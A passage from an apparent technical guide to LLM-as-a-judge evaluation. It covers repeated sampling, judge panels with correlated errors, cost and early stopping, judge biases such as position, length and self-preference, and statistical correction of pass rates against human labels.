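| Unlimited | 0.25 |

The first four extra calls reduce the error by 0.80, but the next five reduce it by only 0.10, and more calls can't bring it below 0.25.

Averaging removes very little error when a judge's scores hardly vary between runs. In Tiwari's study of two very consistent small judges, the average of three runs still missed the human average by 27.7 points out of 100 for LLaMA-3-8B and 18.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

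For yes/no verdicts, the benefit of voting depends on how the judge's errors are spread across criteria. A judge that is right 80% of the time might have an 80% chance of being right on each criterion, in which case a majority of five votes would be right 94% of the time. Or it might always be right on 80% of the criteria and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would leave it at 80%. As with lists of key points, voting lowers accuracy where the judge is right less than half the time. A developer can tell these cases apart by rerunning the judge on a few dozen labeled items.

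A pipeline can average the verdicts instead of voting. Suppose the judge marks the repair cost (B) as met in three of five runs, although the bridge answer does not mention it. A majority vote counts B as fully met, and the answer scores 1.00. Averaging gives v = 0.6 for B and a score of (3 + 1.2 + 1) / 6 = 0.87, which is closer to the correct 0.67. If the judge made the error in only two runs, voting would give the correct score and averaging would give 0.80. Averaging keeps some of the judge's uncertainty in the score, while voting either removes the error or counts it in full.

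### How reliable an average becomes

The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from research on psychological tests, predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability R of a single run:

reliability of k runs = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission against 26 yes/no criteria, five times each. The plans came from a spacecraft-trajectory competition task. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for the total score from a single run. For the average of five runs, the formula gives:

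(5 × 0.748) / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 / 3.992 = 0.937

The paper reports the same value, 0.937, but this does not independently confirm the Spearman-Brown formula, because the standard calculation for the reliability of an average is algebraically the same. A real test would compare the average of the five runs with the average of five new ones.

The formula is still useful for planning. If a single run has a reliability of 0.748, three runs would give about 0.90. GPT-4o-mini's scores in Yagubyan's study had a reliability of 0.575, which five runs would raise to 0.87.

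Even a reliable judge can give the same work a very different score from another judge. In a separate test, del Campo and colleagues had four models score ten plans written by GPT-5. The average score was 19.75 out of 26 when Gemini 3 Pro judged and 10.75 when GPT-5 did. Averaging more runs of either judge would not close this nine-point gap.

For their main comparison, del Campo and colleagues ran the judge only once per plan because they had about 100 plans from each model. Averaging over 100 plans already divides the random error of a single judgment by ten. When the aim is to compare systems, it is usually better to use extra calls on new test questions than to repeat old ones, because new questions also make the result depend less on which questions the developer chose. Repetition is more useful when a decision depends on a single answer.

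### Measured gains in accuracy

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging repeated scores on RewardBench 2, where each question has four responses and only one is correct. The judge gives each response a separate score from 1 to 10 and succeeds if the correct one gets the highest score. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy by 9.8 points at five times the cost.

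A tie for the highest score counted as a failure, and averages tie far less often than whole numbers. The table gives the percentage of questions with each outcome. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

| Outcome | One score | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response wins | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| Tie | 20.4 | 4.5 |
| Wrong response wins | 7.9 | 14.0 |

Averaging broke many ties, mostly in favor of the correct response, but it also made outright wrong choices more common. If every tie was between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would give about 82% accuracy with a single score and 84% with the average. The 9.8-point gain therefore applies only to a pipeline that counts ties as failures.

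Three scores per response achieved about 70% of the gain. At temperature 0, averaging eight scores still raised accuracy, from 72.5% to 77.1%. Lail and Markham also found that adding one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost. GPT-5.4 mini with eight scores reached 79.2% for only 1.2 times the cost of a single score from the larger model. They switched off reasoning in all the models, and note that reasoning might reduce the same random variation as averaging.

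Ties are a problem in other tasks too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) used judges at temperature 0 to choose the best of eight attempts at copying a table from an image. The main judge gave the same score to 37.5% to 49.1% of the pairs of different attempts, and its rankings changed when Kim repeated the scoring. No judge was reliably better than random choice on both datasets.

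Gains are smaller for yes/no verdicts, where a judge's score cannot tie. The table shows Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on SummaC, as balanced accuracy in percent. The last column shows a single run in which the model always chooses the most probable token.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
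| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Voting across repeated judgments added 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes judges worse, but the differences they report are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The main drawback of switching off sampling is that repeated calls return the same judgment, so voting can't improve the result.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found an even smaller benefit on LLMBar, a set of 419 difficult comparisons. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, a gain of about eight correct comparisons from one vote to five. The single-vote figure seems to come from a run at a lower temperature, so the gain may not be entirely due to voting.

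This is because the model repeated its mistakes. The correlation between errors in different runs is 0 if the runs fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The researchers estimated it at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another family, MiniMax. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 points on LLMBar, while predictions that included the correlation were off by less than 1.

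### Panels of different models

A panel of different models can average out errors that only one of them makes. Dalerci and colleagues found that the spread of scores between three judge models was two to four times as large as the spread between reruns of one judge. Adding another model therefore samples a larger source of variation than rerunning the first.

The error formula can be extended to cover this. Let c be the error that all the judges share, and d² the variance of the persistent errors that belong to individual judges. For m judges with one call each:

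expected squared error = c² + d²/m + s²/m

Suppose the persistent part of the earlier example, 0.25, consists of 0.10 that all judges share and 0.15 that differs between them. Five calls to one judge leave an error of 0.45. One call to each of five judges leaves 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.33. Even a very large panel would have an error of 0.10.

Studies of real panels suggest that the shared part is large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth from the average correlation r between the judges' errors:

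effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent judges. As k grows, this value approaches 1/r, so no number of judges this correlated would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. The table also applies the formula to figures from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and to five repeated votes by one model in Yang and colleagues' audit.

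| Votes | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Yang and colleagues: 5 runs of one MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues: 5 runs of one Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 |

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than the best judge. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

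The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to panels, because a developer without labels does not know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. A developer with enough labeled examples to identify the best judge may not need the panel.

Language models also share errors on tasks other than judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the strongest judges may therefore make a panel less independent. These models are old, but Rao and Callison-Burch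 found in 2026 that different kinds of rubric judge still repeated one another's errors, even with the vendors' more capable models.

Kim and colleagues also found that a judge's errors can match those of the system it grades. A judge working from its own answers marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially models from the same company.

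Ignoring shared errors can make a difference between two systems look better supported than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis treated the judges as independent. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors it shares with others. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) uses labeled examples to decide whether to call another judge. When the researchers added four copies of an existing judge to the pool, their method ignored the copies because they provided no new information.

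### What the extra calls cost

Suppose a pipeline has an 8,000-token source and 12 criteria, and every call includes the whole source. One call covering all 12 criteria uses about 8,000 input tokens, not counting the instructions and the answer being evaluated. Making a separate call for each criterion uses 96,000, and making each of those calls five times uses 480,000.

The output grows more slowly. If each verdict and its explanation take 100 tokens, one pass over the criteria produces 1,200 tokens whether the calls are separate or combined, and five passes produce 6,000. The table uses Lail and Markham's listed GPT-5.4 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

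| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined call | 1 | 8,000 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Combined call, five runs | 5 | 40,000 | $0.19 | $0.12 |
| Separate calls | 12 | 96,000 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Separate calls, five runs each | 60 | 480,000 | $1.29 | $0.23 |

The last column assumes that the provider stores the source after the first call and charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again, though actual discounts vary. At that discount, the most expensive method costs about 6 times as much as a single combined call, compared with 34 times without caching.

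Caching depends on the prompt order recommended earlier, with the source first and the criterion last. The provider must also process the source once before it can reuse the result, so if a pipeline sends all 60 calls at once, many may miss the discount. Sending one call first and the rest shortly afterward avoids this.

Some providers also let a developer request several outputs in one call and charge for the input only once. Lail and Markham did this, so eight scores cost only five times as much as one. In the example above, requesting five outputs per call would reduce the calls from 60 to 12 and the input from 480,000 tokens to 96,000, even without caching.

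Running calls in parallel saves time but not money. If each call takes 5 seconds, 60 calls run one after another take five minutes. In parallel, they take about as long as the slowest call, if the provider's rate limits allow that many at once.

### Stopping when the first runs agree

If a pipeline plans five votes on a yes/no question and the first three agree, the last two cannot change the result, so the pipeline can safely skip them. Statisticians call this deterministic curtailment. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) extends the idea to weighted votes and to calls that return no usable answer.

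Stopping as soon as three votes agree takes an average of 3.3 calls instead of 5 when a judge gives the same verdict 90% of the time, and 4.1 when its verdicts are evenly split. The savings therefore come mainly from easy questions.

A looser rule stops after two votes if they agree and otherwise continues until one verdict has a majority of five. With the same 90% judge, it takes 2.4 calls on average, but the chance of ending with the judge's less common verdict rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. For most key points, making fewer calls is probably worth that added risk.

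Some stopping rules appear more accurate because they leave difficult items undecided. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) tested a rule that stops once the judge seems confident enough. It averaged 3.86 calls per item out of a maximum of five. The rule decided only 57.5% of the items, and 90.3% of those decisions were correct. People or another method would have to handle the undecided items. A stricter rule, which stopped only when further votes could not change the majority, averaged 5.29 calls out of a maximum of seven.

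Stopping early cannot save calls that a pipeline has already sent in parallel. The pipeline can instead send three calls at once, then two more only if the first three disagree. This always gives the same verdict as five votes, takes at most two rounds, and averages 3.5 calls for the judge that is right 90% of the time.

For numerical scores, the pipeline can give more calls to the items whose scores vary most, as *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes. Suppose a developer has 12 calls for two answers whose scores have run-to-run variances of 1 and 0.2. With six calls each, the average scores would have variances of 0.17 and 0.03. Ten calls for the first answer and two for the second would give both averages a variance of 0.10, which reduces the larger variance.

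Repeating a judgment makes the average more precise, but the variation between scores is a poor guide to which judgments are wrong. In Lail and Markham's study, the variance of a small judge's scores identified its mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.60. Using that variance to decide when to make extra calls to a larger model gave an accuracy of 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight scores from the small model was cheaper and more accurate.

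## Biases that extra calls leave in place, and checks against human labels

In the error formula for repeated judgments, b is the persistent error that averaging cannot remove. Much of it comes from biases, which push a judge's scores in a consistent direction for reasons unrelated to quality. The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench described how language model judges can favor an answer for its position in the prompt, for its length, or because the judge wrote it. Researchers studying human graders have also identified severity, a tendency to score too low (the opposite of leniency), and halo, the effect of one general impression on every score.

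Repeating an identical request leaves all five biases in place, because every run has the same ones. The table shows how other changes can affect them.

| Bias | Separate call for each criterion | Changing the order | Changing the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Helps with the order of criteria | Helps | Helps with some models |
| Length | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Unclear |
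| Self-preference | No help, perhaps slight harm | Probably no effect | Helps if the models are unrelated |
| Severity | Can shift it either way | Probably no effect | Shifts it unpredictably |
| Halo | Halved it in one test | Untested | Varies by model |

### Position

Researchers usually measure position bias by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge that picks the answer shown first both times, or the answer shown second both times, is choosing by position rather than content.

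In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with four judges on summaries of 200 science articles from The Guardian. Each judge picked a winner from each pair of summaries, shown in both orders. Depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the winner changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs. Coin tosses would change the winner in 50% of pairs, but would favor neither position. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the 53% rate, chose the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both orders. When the article came last, it favored the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

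The same model can also favor the first position on one task and the second on another. In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the same model favored the second position when comparing a set of summaries. Among 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever came second in 794 of 908 such pairs, and whichever came first in one.

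Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench as the gap between the first answer's share of wins and 50%. The gap was 4.1 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a small bias on one task does not rule out a large one on another. Across all 21 judges, the gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models usually had smaller gaps, but GPT-5.4 still had one of 8.3. The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a run-to-run reliability above 0.95, so rerunning them would not have revealed the bias. The measure can also miss a judge that flips often in both directions, because the flips cancel out.

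The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This stops position from deciding the winner but leaves open which answer is better. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it compare the summaries on each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

A judge that checks one answer against key points has no second answer to swap. Position can still matter when a model compares the importance of two key points, and in a combined call it contributes to the rubric interference described earlier. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines another source of position bias, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. Its remedy is to put every score in every position equally often. With the labels "met", "partly met" and "unmet", this takes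 three calls, each starting the list with a different label. A pipeline that already plans three votes can do this without adding calls.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. In Zarei and colleagues' first round, the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then set a target length of 10% of the article, and a program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until it was within a tenth of the target. With this control, the longer summary won about 57% of the time. Some of the longer summaries' wins in the first round may have been deserved, since extra words can hold extra facts.

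Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. The tasks and prompts differ, so both results could be right. But if better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge would show some correlation, so values this close to zero are hard to interpret.

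Key-point scoring favors longer answers by design, and extra calls cannot change this. The usual formula gives credit for each point covered and subtracts nothing for other text, so an answer that copied the whole bridge report would score 1.00. A developer can enforce a word limit with code, as Zarei and colleagues did, or add a negative criterion for irrelevant material.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it overrates its own output more than other models' output. A high score for its own output is not enough evidence, because the output may be good or the judge may be lenient with every model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly marked these criteria as met in its own answers by the rate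 for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

The study covers 12 models, each acting as both writer and judge. Code can check whether an answer meets a criterion on two benchmarks, IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with tests. No program can check the criteria for HealthBench's medical conversations, so the study used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. The table gives the results for two of the judges.

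| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures marked as met | Unrelated models' failures marked as met | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | IFEval | 35.9% | 36.6% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HealthBench | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.9 |

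The IFEval figure for GPT-5 is based on only 32 failures, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 2.5. The LiveCodeBench figure is much more certain. A strong model's mistakes may be subtle enough to fool any judge, but this explains only some of the ratio, not most of it. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, and GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own failures.

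Self-preference varies by judge. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges graded their own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. But GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, which could change its place in a ranking of similar models.

Splitting the rubric into separate calls did not reduce self-preference compared with a single combined call. Using nine open models on IFEval, the researchers tested both methods alongside pairwise comparison and direct scoring, in which one call returns only the fraction of criteria met. Pairwise comparison had by far the most self-preference, while the other three methods had similar, lower levels. On individual verdicts, separate calls had slightly more than the combined call. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away its own failure.

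More reasoning did not reduce favoritism either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% at the default setting to 92% at high reasoning effort, but its favoritism ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. A majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers on LiveCodeBench from 20 to 4. Some favoritism remained because the judges shared errors, as judges on a panel often do.

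*AgentLens* (2026), a system for evaluating coding agents, found a smaller effect in newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same work by GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 agents. The average shift between the two judges was about 4% of the scale, and both preferred the GPT-5.5 agent. Because the check covered only one pair of models, the shift could also reflect a difference in the judges' standards.

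The simplest protection in a key-point pipeline is to use a judge from a different model family than any system under test. The same applies to the extractor, since a model's answer is likely to cover the points that the model would have extracted itself.

### Severity and new model versions

For a yes/no criterion, severity is how much evidence a judge requires before it marks a point as met. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity on graded scores, in an audit with preregistered hypotheses and tests. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five sub-scores and a total from 0 to 1,000, made up 977 of them. The others were English essays that two trained raters had each scored.

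On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would not have noticed this spread. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and may be inaccurate, but this cannot explain differences between the judges. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

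Repeating calls made the scores steadier but no more accurate. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores made some judges harsher and others more lenient on the same essays. A correction for severity derived with one prompt is therefore valid only for that prompt.

The basic correction subtracts the judge's average error on a few essays with human scores. Using ten such essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After a correction based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

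Severity also changed with every new model version:

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change severity without changing agreement with human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. He reached every model through one hosting service, so changes in its software may have contributed to the shifts. During the study, the service withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4.

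A judge that is uniformly too harsh or too lenient does little harm when it alone ranks several systems, but the bias matters when a pipeline has a fixed pass mark, combines verdicts from different judges, or compares this month's scores with last year's.

### Halo

A halo effect occurs when a grader who likes an essay's style also scores its argument and grammar too high. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so some correlation between sub-scores is legitimate. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and the difficulty of each sub-score, and measured halo as the average correlation that remained.

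When the judges and the trained human raters scored the same English essays on the same traits and were analyzed together, the judges showed less halo than the raters. An earlier comparison had found the opposite, with an average halo of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the raters, a result that narrowly met the registered threshold. In that comparison, however, the judges had scored Brazilian essays and the raters had scored English ones, so the language and the rubrics also differed.

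| Essay set | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

In the earlier analysis, the same scores from the human raters had given values between 0.00 and 0.26. The measure evidently depends so much on the method that figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because he ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

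Scoring each of the five skills in a separate call reduced halo for five of the six low-cost judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This shows that the sub-scores became more independent, but not that they became more accurate. Each call still contains the whole answer, so a fluent style can influence every verdict even when the judge cannot see the others.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

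A judge's outputs can also contradict one another. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two such inconsistencies. In the first, scores disagree with comparisons, as when a judge gives answer X a 4 and answer Y a 3 but picks Y in a direct comparison. In the second, comparisons disagree with each other. The judge may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or it may judge X equal to Y and Y equal to Z but prefer X to Z.

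The researchers attribute the first problem mainly to coarse scales and the second mainly to ties. To improve the scores, they ask the judge to use a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, and average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On a five-point scale, for example, a judge that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 has an average of 4.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 4.1. A judge that reports only the most likely score would give 4 in both cases.

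For comparisons, TrustJudge runs both orders and adds up the probabilities of each outcome:

| | X is better | Y is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Y shown first | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The two verdicts conflict, so the usual rule would record a tie. TrustJudge chooses Y, because the judge was slightly more confident in it.

The next table shows results before and after, in percent. The "Sets with a contradiction" column gives the share of five-answer sets with at least one contradiction between comparisons.

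| Judge | Scores that contradict comparisons | Sets with a contradiction | Comparisons that match the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy, especially for the stronger judges. Part of the accuracy gain may come from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as wrong when the reference has a winner. Zarei and colleagues' results support the idea that ties and position effects cause most circular preferences. When a judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs among three summaries, the preferences were circular at most 1.7% of the time.

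A key-point pipeline can use the first remedy by setting v in the score to the probability of "met" instead of 1 or 0. A single call then gives a fractional verdict, but only if the provider reveals token probabilities.

### Checking a sample by hand

None of these remedies shows whether the verdicts are right. That takes human labels, and a basic check runs as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from every system under test, including verdicts of both "met" and "unmet".
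2. Have two people label each item without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Record how often they agree, then settle the differences.
4. Calculate error rates separately for extraction, weighting and verdicts.
5. Keep the labeled items and run them again whenever the model or prompt changes.

Reviewing only the claims that the judge rejected misses any false claims it accepted. In the cardiology study described earlier, such a review would have missed an estimated 450 false claims.

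Separate results for each stage matter because a correct verdict can still produce a wrong score, as with the invented bridge toll. Checking only the verdicts would miss that error.

For step 5, Sunkavalli calculated how many essays a developer would have to rescore to notice a change in severity in a new version. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100.

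### Correcting the pass rate

Labels also make it possible to correct a judge's overall pass rate. The correction needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly met points that the judge marks as met, and specificity is the share of truly unmet points that it marks as unmet. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

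true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 70% of key points as met, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

(0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71

Counting confirms this. Of 1,000 key points, about 714 are truly met and 286 are not. The judge marks 90% of the met points (643) and 20% of the unmet points (57) as met, for a total of 700.

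The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With the same judge, a true rate of 30% would appear as 41%, and a true rate of 90% would appear as 83%. Raw scores are therefore too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones, and every difference between systems shrinks to 70% of its real size.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity come from a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance that includes this uncertainty. Without their small-sample adjustments, it is:

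variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of verdicts, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The labeled sample has m₁ truly met points and m₀ truly unmet ones. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is 71% plus or minus 8 points. Treating the judge as perfect would give 70% plus or minus 3 points, which is too narrow. The formula also assumes independent items, but several verdicts on one answer give less information than the same number from different answers.

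Using 200 human labels to correct the judge may not be worthwhile. If people labeled 200 random key points and ignored the judge, the interval would be about 6 points either way, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected judge can do better than human labels alone, however many verdicts it gives. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of comparisons that users voted on, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

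### A more efficient sample

A better plan for the same 200 labels is to draw 100 from the points that the judge marked as met and 100 from those it marked as unmet. For the judge in the example, the expected result is:

| | Truly met | Truly unmet | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met (700 verdicts) | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Judge: unmet (300 verdicts) | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Weighting each row by its share of all verdicts gives a true rate of 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.716, which matches the earlier result apart from rounding. The 95% interval is now only about 5 points either way.

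Each row of the table needs to be weighted by its share of all verdicts before calculating sensitivity and specificity, because rejected points make up half of the sample but only 30% of the verdicts. Without this weighting, the table gives an incorrect sensitivity of 92 / (92 + 24) = 79% and an incorrect specificity of 76 / (76 + 8) = 90%. Putting these figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula would wrongly give a true rate of 87%.

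### When the correction fails

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When J is small, the formula magnifies every error. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, J is 0.10, so an error of 2 percentage points in the observed rate becomes 20 percentage points in the result. The formula can also return a negative rate, as it would if the judge in the earlier example marked only 15% of key points as met.

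The correction formula also fails when a developer measures the judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another. The pass rate can differ between the systems, but sensitivity and specificity must be the same. Self-preference makes specificity differ. As a judge, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench but only about 2% of those from unrelated models, so no single specificity could correct both.

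*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. LLM judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | One correction for both models | PPI++ for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
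| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead into a large deficit, and its 95% interval (−49 to −19) excluded the true difference. A developer who had calculated J for each model would have seen a warning sign, because J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

PPI++, the method in the last column, starts from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

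estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all items − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The number λ (lambda) shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge has almost no influence. PPI++ was the most dependable method Fiedler tested, but it still overstated Gemma's lead in biology. It also needs separate labels for every system. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems.

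### When people disagree

All of these calculations treat human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle their differences. If the labels contain errors, even a perfect judge will look flawed. Suppose 71% of key points are truly met and a person mislabels a random 10% of all key points. A judge that was always right would then appear to have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 79%. Using those figures to adjust the judge's pass rate would make the rate less accurate.

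Specificity falls more because unmet points are less common, so met points mislabeled as unmet make up a larger share of the points labeled unmet. On a difficult benchmark where most points are unmet, sensitivity falls more for the same reason.

Agreement between people is therefore a realistic standard for a judge. On Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the essay set. The best judge on each set correlated at 0.51 to 0.69 with one of the raters, which is closer to human performance than it appears from the raw figures. But the best judge had a smaller typical error than the second human rater on only one of the four sets, partly because correlation ignores how harshly a judge scores.

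Settling disagreements can improve labels when one person has missed a sentence, but it cannot produce a true answer when the criterion is ambiguous. If two people disagree about whether "the repairs will be expensive" covers the cost of 4 million, the criterion needs rewording before anyone uses it to measure a judge. Disagreement between models can help find ambiguous criteria. When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges agreed least, self-preference fell.
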